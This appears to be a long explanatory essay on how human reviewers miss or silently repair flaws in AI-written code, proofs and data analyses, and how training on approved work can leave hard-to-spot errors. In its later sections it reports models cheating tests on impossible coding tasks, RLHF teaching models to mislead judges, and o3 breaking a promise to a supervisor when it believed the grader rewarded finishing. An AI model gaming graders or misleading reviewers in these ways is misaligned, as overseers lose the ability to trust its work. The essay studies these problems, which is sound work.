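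Telling reviewers that AI wrote code can change how they spend their time. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) planted faults in code written by people, told 32 practitioners that AI had written certain parts, and tracked their eye movements. Participants looked at those parts for up to 60% longer when the code was complex, but their eye movements gave no sign of more detailed reading. The researchers did not count the faults participants found. The extra time might have gone into finding faults or into making sense of faulty lines.

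The labelled code also came with the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and 14 participants used the prompt when reviewing. Some treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, while others read it as background. Checking against the prompt could expose a line that does the wrong thing, but reading the prompt as background could hide the error, because the reviewer would already know what the line ought to do.

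Some people prefer code they think a person wrote. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 125 participants, mostly Master's students, chose between pairs of AI-written security fixes. After each choice, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one of the two. Some participants switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted that they did so because of its supposed author, but most ignored the information. Switching is a form of deference, though the experiment did not test whether it led people to accept a flaw.

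In surveys, programmers describe themselves as more suspicious of AI code than these experiments suggest. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 65% of the 239 practitioners surveyed said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human ones. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were less willing to accept a revision without further explanation if AI had written it, even after it had passed its tests. For changes meant to tidy code without altering its behaviour, 146 people rated the AI revision lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher, although the wording of the questions may have exaggerated the gap.

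Suspicion helps only if it leads to the right kind of check. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves could be enough to approve an AI-written change, compared with 29% for a human-written one. A reviewer who has already misread `page_count` could work through the case of 101 items by dividing and rounding up to get 6. The check would succeed because it tested the reviewer's version of the function. Respondents also said they were more likely to rewrite part of the logic when the code came from AI, which would work better if they then compared their version with the original.

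### When output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled around 90% of them as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

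He and colleagues provide good evidence against a large and obvious loss of quality. They estimate that reverts per developer, which undo earlier changes, grew by a factor of 1.4, while pull requests as a whole grew by a factor of 1.8. If AI had doubled both a developer's output and the share of bad changes, reverts would have quadrupled. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after an AI-authored change, though the researchers could not match fixes to the files that caused the problem.

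Reverts are much worse at revealing flaws that nobody has noticed. A revert happens only if somebody sees the problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of correcting it. With `page_count`, a customer might not realise that the 101st item is missing. A developer who did find the bug would probably fix the one line, which would not count as a revert. Flawed code that looks reasonable and works on ordinary inputs is the most likely to get past a capable reader, and also the least likely to be reverted.

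He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall, which is another reason for caution. The company's records don't show whether developers were clearing up old bugs or fixing new ones that AI had introduced.

Human reviewers may not have kept up, even though reverts stayed steady. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviews with a written human comment fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%. Approvals without a comment, which reveal least about what the reviewer did, stayed at about half. Automated reviewers may have caught some bugs that people missed, although Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which AI assistance helped reviewers find a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones.

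Review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on changes made with AI, and to 46% on other changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. When nobody reads a change closely, a bug is more likely to get through because nobody saw it than because a reviewer mentally corrected it without noticing.

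### What running the code can reveal

Reviewers can catch their own unnoticed repairs more easily in code than in an ordinary written proof, because they can run the code exactly as written. A reviewer who has mentally repaired `page_count` without noticing expects 6 pages for 101 items. Running the function gives 5, which reveals the repair. Someone who rereads a proof may make the same repair every time, unless they translate the proof into Lean.

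But running code checks only the inputs someone tries. At 20 items to a page, `page_count` is wrong for 19 of every 20 totals, so a total chosen at random would almost certainly expose the bug. The test with 100 items passes because 100 is a multiple of 20, and people tend to choose round numbers. Other bugs affect so few inputs that even thousands of random tests could miss them. A Lean proof, by contrast, covers every case in its statement.

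A test's expected answer also has to come from somewhere other than the code being tested. If an AI system writes a test by running `page_count` on 101 items and recording the result, the test will treat the wrong answer, 5, as correct and will pass despite the bug. A reviewer who reads that test has another chance to notice the error, but may also repair it mentally without noticing.

Programs keep running after approval, so users eventually try inputs that reviewers did not. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey in which 99% of respondents said they had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and only 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running it. These answers show that use can expose bugs that review missed, but not how many bugs remain hidden or how many were missed because a reviewer mentally corrected the code without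 noticing.

A program has done its job if it gives the right output for every input it will ever receive, even if its author never thought about rounding, whereas a proof can reach a true conclusion and still be invalid. `page_count` works on a website that always loads items in full batches of 20. But programmers reuse code, and the function will fail when someone copies it to a site that doesn't, just as "divide by x" fails once x no longer has to be positive.

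## Planted errors in peer review and the checking of data analyses

Someone reviewing a clinical trial has to judge it from a paper of a few thousand words, because they can't rerun the trial the way a programmer can rerun a function. If the paper leaves out a step, the reviewer must decide whether the researchers skipped it or did it without reporting it. Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers report.

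### Three experiments on medical reviewers

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues made up a paper about a trial in which the drug propranolol appeared to relieve migraine. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it and sent it to all the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a real paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers.

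Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran the largest of the three experiments, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*. They recruited 607 reviewers from the BMJ, another general medical journal, and sent them the same three papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper.

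| Study | Reviews returned | Main errors planted | Average share reported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 | 29% to 33% |

Some errors were much easier to find than others. In all three of Schroter's papers, reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, meaning that the method of assigning patients to treatments could favour one group. The study was designed mainly to test short training courses, which made little difference. A Cochrane review of ten studies likewise concludes that training may improve error detection slightly.

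Baxt and colleagues also found that 68% of reviewers failed to notice that the migraine trial's results did not support its conclusions. This is a different kind of failure from overlooking a detail in the methods, because a reviewer's main job is usually to judge whether the results support the conclusions.

Reviewers may have believed the conclusion for reasons unrelated to the paper. Doctors already prescribe propranolol to prevent migraines, so an emergency physician could easily believe that it also relieves them. A reviewer who relied on that knowledge would have added support that the trial did not provide. This is only a guess, since the study did not ask reviewers why they accepted the conclusion, and some may have barely compared it with the results.

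### What an unreported error means

These studies count the errors that reviewers wrote down. For an earlier report on the BMJ trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues had two raters count the errors reported in each review. A reviewer who did not report a flaw may have missed it, noticed it but thought it minor, or assumed that the researchers had dealt with it. Only the last could be a silent repair, and only if the reviewer didn't realise they were making an assumption.

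Reviewers may also have noticed errors that they didn't list. In 2015, Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, wrote that he had once inserted eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom spotted more than five. He was probably describing the experiment by Godlee and colleagues, although the number of reviewers is different. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, replied in a letter that she had been one of those reviewers. She had told the journal that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three of them and offered a fuller list, which the journal never asked for. She was sure that many other reviewers had done the same.

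Smith answered that Greenhalgh had no evidence for this and that, as far as he could remember, she was wrong. He added that the BMJ had run similar studies more than once.

Reviewers who recommended rejection reported the most errors. They should have reported the fewest if reviewers reported few errors mainly because they stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper. In Baxt's study, the 117 reviewers who recommended rejection reported 39% of the major errors, the 67 who asked for revisions reported 30%, and the 15 who would have accepted the paper reported 17%. Similarly, in the study by Schroter and colleagues, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper reported the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest.

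Greenhalgh's explanation may still account for some of the errors that the harsher reviewers didn't mention. But it can't explain why the 15 reviewers who would have accepted the migraine paper didn't mention most of the major errors, because they had every reason to report a serious problem if they saw one. They must have overlooked these errors, thought them unimportant or explained them away. The published figures don't include the kind of reviewer comments needed to distinguish between these possibilities.

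Godlee and colleagues hid the authors' names from some reviewers, and this made no significant difference to how many weaknesses the reviewers reported. Reviewers who could see the names were, if anything, more likely to recommend rejection. So it seems unlikely that the reviewers missed errors out of respect for these particular authors, though they may have trusted medical researchers in general to get the basics right.

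The reviewers' opinion of the result may have mattered more. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, who sent each of 210 reviewers one of two versions of a trial report. The versions were identical except that the main finding was positive in one, while the other showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the positive version's methods higher.

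Both groups of reviewers read identical methods, so something else must have raised one group's scores. Those reviewers may have given the researchers the benefit of the doubt because the result looked like a success. Or the other group may have searched harder for errors, because people wonder what went wrong when a trial finds nothing. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation, since Emerson and colleagues assigned the versions at random and neither group is likely to have known more about trials.

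### Missing conditions in statistics papers

When the work under review is a proof, it is easier to tell what a reader must have added, because a computer can establish exactly which condition is missing. In *KAPPA*, She and Wang (2026) describe software that does this for statistics papers. AI agents translate each theorem and its proof into Lean, following the paper's own argument instead of looking for a new one. Where the argument needs something the paper doesn't provide, the agents record a problem and leave the repair to the authors.

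The software distinguishes between a "fair implicit step", which any careful reader would fill in the same way, and an "assumption gap", where a step needs a condition that the paper neither states nor implies. A fair implicit step is close to an acceptable omission. For example, one of the papers that She and Wang wrote to test the software divides by the standard deviation, s, without considering whether s could be 0. This is the same kind of omission as in the "divide by x" example, but here it is harmless, because if s is 0, all the observations are equal and the claim reduces to 0 being at most 0. The agents filled in this case and passed the proof.

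#### An omission that reached the journal

She and Wang also ran the software on three published papers whose authors had later publicly corrected errors in them. They used the uncorrected versions and kept the corrections from the agents. In all three papers, the software found the error that had later been corrected.

One of the papers is about random quantities that occasionally take extremely large values. The software recorded problems in eight of the twelve results it checked, although the authors' correction mentions only one of them. She and Wang confirmed the others by hand. Most of the problems were minor and none affected the paper's main result, but two theorems are false as stated.

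Three of the eight problems were the same omission. The paper defines a class of quantities that are always greater than 0, then gives several tests for whether a quantity belongs to the class. As written, three of the tests accept a quantity that is always 0, which the definition excludes. The journal version adds the missing condition to two of these tests but not to the third. Another result holds only if the quantity varies, and the journal version does not state that condition either.

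These omissions are good candidates for silent repair. A reader who has just seen the definition knows that the quantities are meant to be positive, and may carry that condition over to the next result without noticing that it isn't there. But nobody recorded what the referees thought, and they may never have considered a quantity that is always 0, because it is such a dull example. A language model given the paper without the rest of the software overlooked the same two conditions that are still missing from the journal version, so overlooking them doesn't take years of experience in the field.

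Another of the three papers calls a corollary "a direct consequence" of an earlier theorem. A reader checking this must confirm that the theorem's conditions hold in every case the corollary covers, and in some cases one condition fails. The authors posted a correction seven years after the paper. The corollary is true, and they fixed the proof by changing a factor of two in the theorem's condition to three.

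#### A generous answer key

She and Wang gave a flawed proof too much credit themselves. In one of their test papers, they planted a false lemma about the sample variance, s², which measures how spread out observations are. The next result is that s² is at most 2 if every observation is between −1 and 1. Its proof uses the false lemma to derive a bound of 1, which would imply the bound of 2.

Before running the software, She and Wang wrote an answer key that listed the lemma as this proof's only error. The software flagged another problem. With the lemma corrected, the argument shows only that s² is at most n/(n − 1), where n is the number of observations. That bound is never more than 2, so the result is true, but it is always more than 1, so the proof as written still fails. The observations 1 and −1, for example, have a sample variance of 2. She and Wang accepted this and wrote that their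 key had been too generous.

Someone who knew the correct lemma might read the proof as going straight from n/(n − 1) to 2, and so approve an argument it doesn't make. In that case, the people who planted the error would have repaired it without noticing. But they don't say whether this happened, and they may just not have checked the middle step.

The software makes charitable assumptions too, but it writes them down. Another test paper claims that a quantity is positive for every p in "the unit interval", which is false if the interval includes its endpoints, 0 and 1. In the proof, p and 1 − p are both positive, so the agents took the authors to mean the interval without its endpoints. They proved that version, showed that the version with endpoints was false, and recorded that the authors needed to say which they meant.

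She and Wang's case studies cover 42 results in seven papers, which they consider too few to estimate error rates. They also chose the three published papers because they knew each contained an error. Their results show that published theorems can omit conditions they need, but not how often this happens.

### What human and AI reviewers object to

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They planted no errors in the papers. They split the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating the criticisms of papers in their own fields. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it was significant and had enough evidence behind it.

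On a measure that combined all three ratings, an AI reviewer running GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Reviewers running Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated humans. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. All three models are now well behind the best available.

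When two people reviewed the same paper, the second raised on average only 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1% of them. Since reviewers normally leave out about three quarters of what a colleague would have said, a reviewer not mentioning a particular flaw is weak evidence that they repaired it, or even that they didn't see it.

About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. One paper in the study presented a method for simulating molecules, and an AI reviewer read its code. The method repeatedly solves an equation that can break down when two of its inputs are nearly the same. The AI reviewer found that neither the paper nor the code guarded against this, and the program stopped with an error when given such a case. Two of a human reviewer's comments on the same paper were about comparing the method with others and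 extending it. A specialist could well have assumed that the code included a safeguard, as good code of this kind often does, but human reviewers also often have no time to read the code.

Kim and colleagues found that three weaknesses accounted for most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms: they lacked knowledge of the subfield's conventions, lost track of material in long papers, and made too much of minor issues. A human specialist who knows that everyone in the field calibrates an instrument in a certain way won't object when a paper doesn't mention it. The specialist assumes the calibration was done, and an AI reviewer that objects to the omission is usually wrong. But the specialist would make the same assumption about a paper whose authors had forgotten to calibrate the instrument.

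More AI reviewers might not catch many of the flaws that one of them misses. On a separate measure of overlap, pairs of AI reviewers scored 21% and pairs of human reviewers 3%. The study can't show how many flaws no reviewer caught, because nobody knew in advance what was wrong with the papers.

### How a reader repairs a data analysis

An AI system that analyses data usually produces code, numbers and a paragraph of explanation. Suppose it examines the records of 100 people who took a drug for high blood pressure and reports that their average reading fell from 140 to 133. A 7-point fall is believable for such a drug.

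Five of the patients never came back for the second reading, and the clinic's database recorded a 0 for each of them. The other 95 still averaged 140. The system included the zeros:

(95 × 140 + 5 × 0) / 100 = 133

The drug had no effect. Average blood pressure fell only because the analysis counted the five missing patients' readings as 0. A doctor who reads "average reading at follow-up" will probably take it to mean the average for patients who had a reading, because a living patient can't have a blood pressure of 0. If the doctor then approves the result, they have repaired the analysis without noticing, by assuming that it left out the missing patients.

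Readers can also assume there was a control group when there wasn't. A reader who sees that blood pressure "fell by 7 points" may think it fell 7 points more than in similar people who did not take the drug. People often join a study like this one because they had an unusually high reading, and their next reading would tend to be lower even without treatment. Similarly, if one clinic records weight in kilograms and another in pounds, a reader of the combined results may assume that somebody converted them.

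Running the code exposes these repairs less easily than with `page_count`, where the reviewer knows the right answer. Nobody knows in advance what the average blood pressure should be, so a reviewer who reruns the analysis and gets 133 again may feel reassured. To find the error, they would have to look at the individual readings, where the five zeros would be obvious.

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) observed 22 analysts checking analyses written by AI. The analysts could read an explanation in English, inspect the code, and look at charts and tables of the data. The study aimed to describe how people check analyses, not to measure how many errors they catch or why they miss the rest. The English explanation seems the most likely of these materials to lead analysts to repair an error without noticing, because a sentence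 like "We averaged the follow-up readings" can describe both the analysis the system ran and the one it should have run.

As with proofs, researchers could look for silent repairs by asking reviewers afterwards what they had approved. In the blood pressure example, they would only need to ask how many patients the follow-up average included. A reviewer who had mentally excluded the missing patients would say 95, which is wrong for the analysis they approved, while one who had never thought about missing patients would probably say 100 or not know. The question works only if reviewers know that five patients were missing.

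### When experts disagree about the repair

Counting the zeros was clearly a mistake, but experts can reasonably disagree about what the system should have done instead. The simplest choice is to leave the five patients out. That is misleading if they stayed away because the drug made them ill, since the average would then include only people who tolerated it. Another choice is to estimate their readings from those of similar patients, which works only if the missing patients would have responded as those patients did.

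Two reviewers could therefore approve the same analysis while one assumes the system left the patients out and the other assumes it estimated their readings. In a proof, the mathematics limits how a reader can fill a gap. The proof of Claim A needs x not to be 0, and a reader either has a reason for that or doesn't. But two good statisticians can disagree about how to handle missing patients, each with a reason for their choice.

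The choice of analysis can change the answer. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their ratings of one another's work readily explained the differences.

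This makes it harder to interpret planted-error studies. A false lemma has a counterexample, so anyone who passes it has made a mistake. But whether a weakness in a trial counts as an error is a matter of judgement, and a reviewer who doesn't report it may disagree that it is one. Greenhalgh complained in her letter that the BMJ treated review as a technical search for errors when it was a matter of interpretation and judgement. Smith replied that editors spent most of their discussions on interpretation, and that some of the planted errors concerned it. If so, the reviewers who passed those errors may have had a defensible view of them.

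Reviewers can disagree widely even about papers with no planted errors. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same tenth or so of the submissions. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

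## What unnoticed repairs do to approval rates and training

Developers who see only reviewers' verdicts can't tell whether a reviewer repaired a flaw without noticing, missed it, or deferred to the AI. All three raise the approval rate, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much.

### Approval rates in a small model

In this made-up example, an AI system writes 1,000 proofs, of which 700 are sound and 300 are flawed. Reviewers notice the flaw in 60% of the flawed proofs and reject those. They pass 95% of the sound proofs and reject the other 5% by mistake.

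| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Flawed | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| All proofs | 785 | 215 | 1,000 |

The reviewers pass 78.5% of the proofs, although only 70% are sound. About 15% of what they pass is flawed.

A developer who knows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake can correct for this. If a share s of the proofs is sound, reviewers pass 0.95s + 0.4(1 − s) of them. Setting this equal to 0.785 gives s = 0.7, the true share. But the correction works only while reviewers keep noticing 60% of flaws, and training can change that figure even if reviewers are as careful as before.

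### Training on approved work

Suppose 150 proofs contain obvious flaws and another 150 contain hidden ones, such as gaps that experienced readers tend to fill in for themselves. If reviewers notice 90% of the obvious flaws and 30% of the hidden ones, they still notice 60% overall.

The developer discards every rejected proof and trains a second version of the system on the approved ones. For simplicity, assume the second version writes sound and flawed proofs in the same proportions as the approved set.

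| Kind of proof | Share in first version | Reviewers pass | Share in second version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound | 70% | 95% | 84.7% |
| Obvious flaw | 15% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Hidden flaw | 15% | 70% | 13.4% |

Training has cut the share of flawed proofs from 30% to about 15%. But 87.5% of the remaining flaws are hidden, so the same reviewers would now notice only 37.5% of flaws. They would pass about 90% of the second version's proofs. A developer who still assumed that reviewers noticed 60% of flaws would calculate that 9% of the proofs were flawed, when the true share is about 15%.

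Hidden flaws became slightly rarer too, because reviewers passed 70% of the proofs that contained them, compared with 78.5% of all proofs. In this model, a kind of proof becomes more common only if reviewers pass it more often than average. If reviewers silently repaired a particular gap every time, they would pass proofs with that gap as often as sound ones. Repeated rounds of training would then remove the other flaws, but the ratio of proofs with this gap to sound proofs would stay the same.

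Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general version of this rule. Biologists know it as the Price equation and use it to describe how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form, it is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly an output shows a trait, T is the average of s across the system's outputs, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies an output's probability. The trait spreads if training makes the outputs that show it more likely. In the table, ω for a proof with a hidden flaw is 0.7/0.785, or about 0.89.

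Soubki and colleagues simulated a small system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They rewarded only the quality of the answers, but made another trait more common among the good ones. Training increased that trait as well. When they made it more common among the bad answers, training reduced it. They call this effect "trait hitchhiking".

A habit of dividing by x without checking could spread in the same way. Reviewers would approve proofs like that of Claim A, where the habit does no harm, and training could then reinforce the habit until it led to a false proof like that of Claim B. This is an inference from the formula, since Soubki and colleagues did not study reviewers.

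Real training may not follow the model. A system penalised for obvious flaws might learn to justify its steps more carefully in general, which would reduce hidden flaws too. It might also learn to make its proofs look more careful than they are. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such work could eventually replace the model's assumptions with measurements.

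### A second reviewer with the same blind spot

Suppose the developer accepts a proof only if two reviewers pass it, and each reviewer misses 40% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 16% of flaws, so 48 of 300 flawed proofs will be accepted. But if both find the same half of the flaws hard to notice, and each misses 70% of those and 10% of the obvious ones, both will miss 49% of the hidden flaws (0.7 × 0.7) and 1% of the obvious ones (0.1 × 0.1). That is 25% of all the flaws, so 75 of the 300 flawed proofs will be accepted.

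As with the double grading for *The Open Proof Corpus*, comparing the two reviewers' verdicts would not reveal the problem. They would disagree about 30% of the flawed proofs. Someone who assumed that the reviewers made mistakes independently would naturally conclude that each missed about 18% of flaws, less than half the true figure.

The reviewers in this example don't influence each other, and they often disagree even about hidden flaws. If their training were so similar that they filled in exactly the same gaps, they would pass the same 40% of the flaws, and the second reviewer would catch nothing the first had passed.

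### Why the remaining errors may be hard to catch

The model fits the argument of Bowkis and colleagues that training for human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. They are most concerned about tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how relevant an honesty test is to whether a system is safe. Reviewers may approve incorrect answers on such tasks.

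People also write with reviewers in mind, but Bowkis and colleagues claim that developers optimise AI-written research for human approval more strongly. They add that AI agents can produce a lot of research quickly, which pressures reviewers to work faster.

They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people rarely make. For example, an agent might write a test for whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals and name the file `scheming_test.py`. The model being tested could work out the test's purpose from the name. A reviewer would probably miss this, because a clear file name is normally good practice. Silent repair is less likely here, since the reviewer has no familiar correct version to read in place of the mistake. If AI errors become stranger, reviewers may therefore miss more of them outright and silently repair fewer.

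AI-written studies may also share errors, because copies of one model share their training and studies by different agents can rest on the same assumption. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false.

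Silent repair could make a shared assumption harder to find. If every study leaves the assumption out and every reviewer supplies it without noticing, nobody who later combines the studies will see that they all depend on it.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields later work exposes errors that reviewers missed. They think safety research can't rely on this, because a developer who believes a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

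As an example of misleading work by current systems, they report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. They acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

### Evidence that training can favour pleasing the grader

The most direct experiment on this is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training a system towards answers that people rate highly. They had people judge a model's work from before and after this training, allowing three minutes to assess an answer about a long story or ten minutes for a program.

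After training, the judges approved the model's work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. Wen and colleagues found that, on tasks the model got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted wrong answers about 24 points more often and wrong programs about 18 points more often.

The programming task resembles the earlier model. Wen and colleagues found that judges usually checked a program with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. Relying on those two tests is like testing `page_count` only on 100 items. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read but made fewer of the errors people usually look for. Most of the judges' mistakes were probably misses, since a program that passes every test they try gives them no sign of a flaw.

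However, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports serious problems with the training. In the story task, the software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The model that scored the answers was not given the story, so it could reward answers only for sounding right.

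When the post's researchers supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human judging. They also found that the software had cut off about 30% of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does, although the post's researchers accept their general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

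More recent evidence concerns automated graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes its grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped.

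Both copies then received a coding task. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish the task without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar upward trend in tests of coding style, such as which kind of loop the model wrote, though the trend's strength varied between tests. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a check on the method in which the researchers trained three other models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model favoured.

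The study gives no evidence of how often reviewers silently repair flawed work, because its grader was an automated scorer and no person read a proof or program with a gap in it. It does suggest how a system might respond to reviewers who make repairs. If a system had learned that reviewers usually fill in a certain kind of step, and its behaviour depended on their approval, it might leave out that step whenever it could not justify it. In the small model, hidden flaws survive even if the system knows nothing about reviewers' habits, because the flawed work passes review.

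### The case for optimism

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about research that people can test by experiment or check mathematically. Physicists and biologists often disagree about how to interpret a result, but they have made clear progress over time by making predictions and running further experiments. Much safety research works similarly, and experiments on AI models are often faster than laboratory experiments.

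Carlsmith also sets a more modest target than judging superhuman research. Reviewers need to recognise work as good as that of the best human experts, and a large amount of that work could then help with harder problems. Companies have commercial reasons to solve this evaluation problem, since they need to evaluate AI work in many other fields.

AI systems can also help with reviewing, by dividing a difficult judgement into smaller ones or arguing opposite sides for a human judge. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Saunders and colleagues in which AI-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. That is encouraging, but summaries are much easier to check than research.

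Carlsmith is less optimistic about research that nobody can test before relying on it, such as an argument about how a future system will behave. People mostly have to judge such research by thinking it through, and they have a weaker record of reaching agreement that way. Carlsmith also notes that researchers usually have good reason to believe a human colleague is trying to do good work, but may lack similar evidence about an AI system.

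An experiment can expose a reviewer's silent repair only if the flaw changes a result that somebody compares with an independent expectation. Running `page_count` on 101 items would expose one, but rerunning the blood pressure analysis would not.

Bowkis and colleagues would add that even experiments that seem straightforward involve many judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for. Carlsmith agrees that combining experiments into a safety assessment takes judgement. They differ mainly on how much of the work people and AI systems can check before that assessment. If most of it can be tested well, reviewers will have fewer steps to take on trust or fill in themselves.

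### How to measure the effect

Planted-error studies can measure how often reviewers notice each kind of flaw, and these rates are the inputs to the small model. Researchers could also separate repairs from misses by planting flaws in matched pairs. Both versions would contain the same flawed passage, but a reader could fix it in only one.

She and Wang's test paper, which contains a false lemma about sample variance, suggests such a pair. Its proof uses the lemma to derive a bound of 1. The flaw is fixable because the correct lemma still supports the paper's claim that the variance is at most 2.

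If the claim were "at most 1.5" instead and the proof stayed the same, the bound of 1 would still imply the claim. But the flaw would be fatal because the claim would be false: the observations 1 and −1 have a sample variance of 2.

Each reviewer should see only one version, because seeing both would draw attention to the difference. A reviewer who missed the false lemma or took it on trust has little reason to judge the two versions differently. A reviewer who substituted the correct lemma would approve the first claim but might find that the second does not follow.

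Suppose 70% of reviewers pass the fixable version, 40% pass the fatal one, and nobody mentions the lemma. For about 30% of reviewers, the verdict would seem to depend on whether a repair was possible, even though none of them recorded making one.

Some reviewers might reject the fatal version because they already know the claim is false, so the pairs should use claims whose truth is hard to judge without the proof. The comparison would also miss reviewers who substitute the correct lemma out of habit without checking whether it supports the claim, because they would pass both versions.

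A restatement test could identify some of these reviewers. After a reviewer approves the proof, the researchers take it away and ask the reviewer to write down the lemma exactly as the author stated it. The researchers must do this before telling anyone that the proof contains an error.

| What the reviewer did | Fixable version | Fatal version | Lemma restated after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent repair, followed through | Pass | Reject | Correct lemma |
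| Silent repair out of habit | Pass | Pass | Correct lemma |
| Miss | Pass | Pass | False lemma or no clear memory |
| Deference | Pass | Pass | False lemma, accepted on trust |
| Open repair | Pass with a correction | Reject | False lemma and its correction |

Memory complicates the results because a reviewer may skim past the false lemma, then write the correct one, the only version they know. Researchers could ask some reviewers to restate the lemma immediately after reading it and others to restate it at the end. If the later group wrote the correct lemma more often, memory would probably explain part of the difference. Another group could review a sound proof, which would show how accurately people restate a correct lemma.

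These questions matter even when reviewers' verdicts are accurate, because people may score well by relying on what they already know, as Recchia and colleagues suggested in their reanalysis of earlier conversations.

To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to run the same tests before and after it. They would need an independent count of each kind of flaw, for instance from Lean, and the share of each kind that reviewers notice. If reviewers noticed each kind as often as before but caught a smaller share of flaws overall, the mix must have shifted towards the kinds they are more likely to miss.

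Bowkis and colleagues propose a related exercise in which one team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team would try to find them with AI help. This would show which errors can escape different kinds of review, but errors hidden on purpose may not resemble those that training happens to leave behind.

### Flaws that researchers have already labelled

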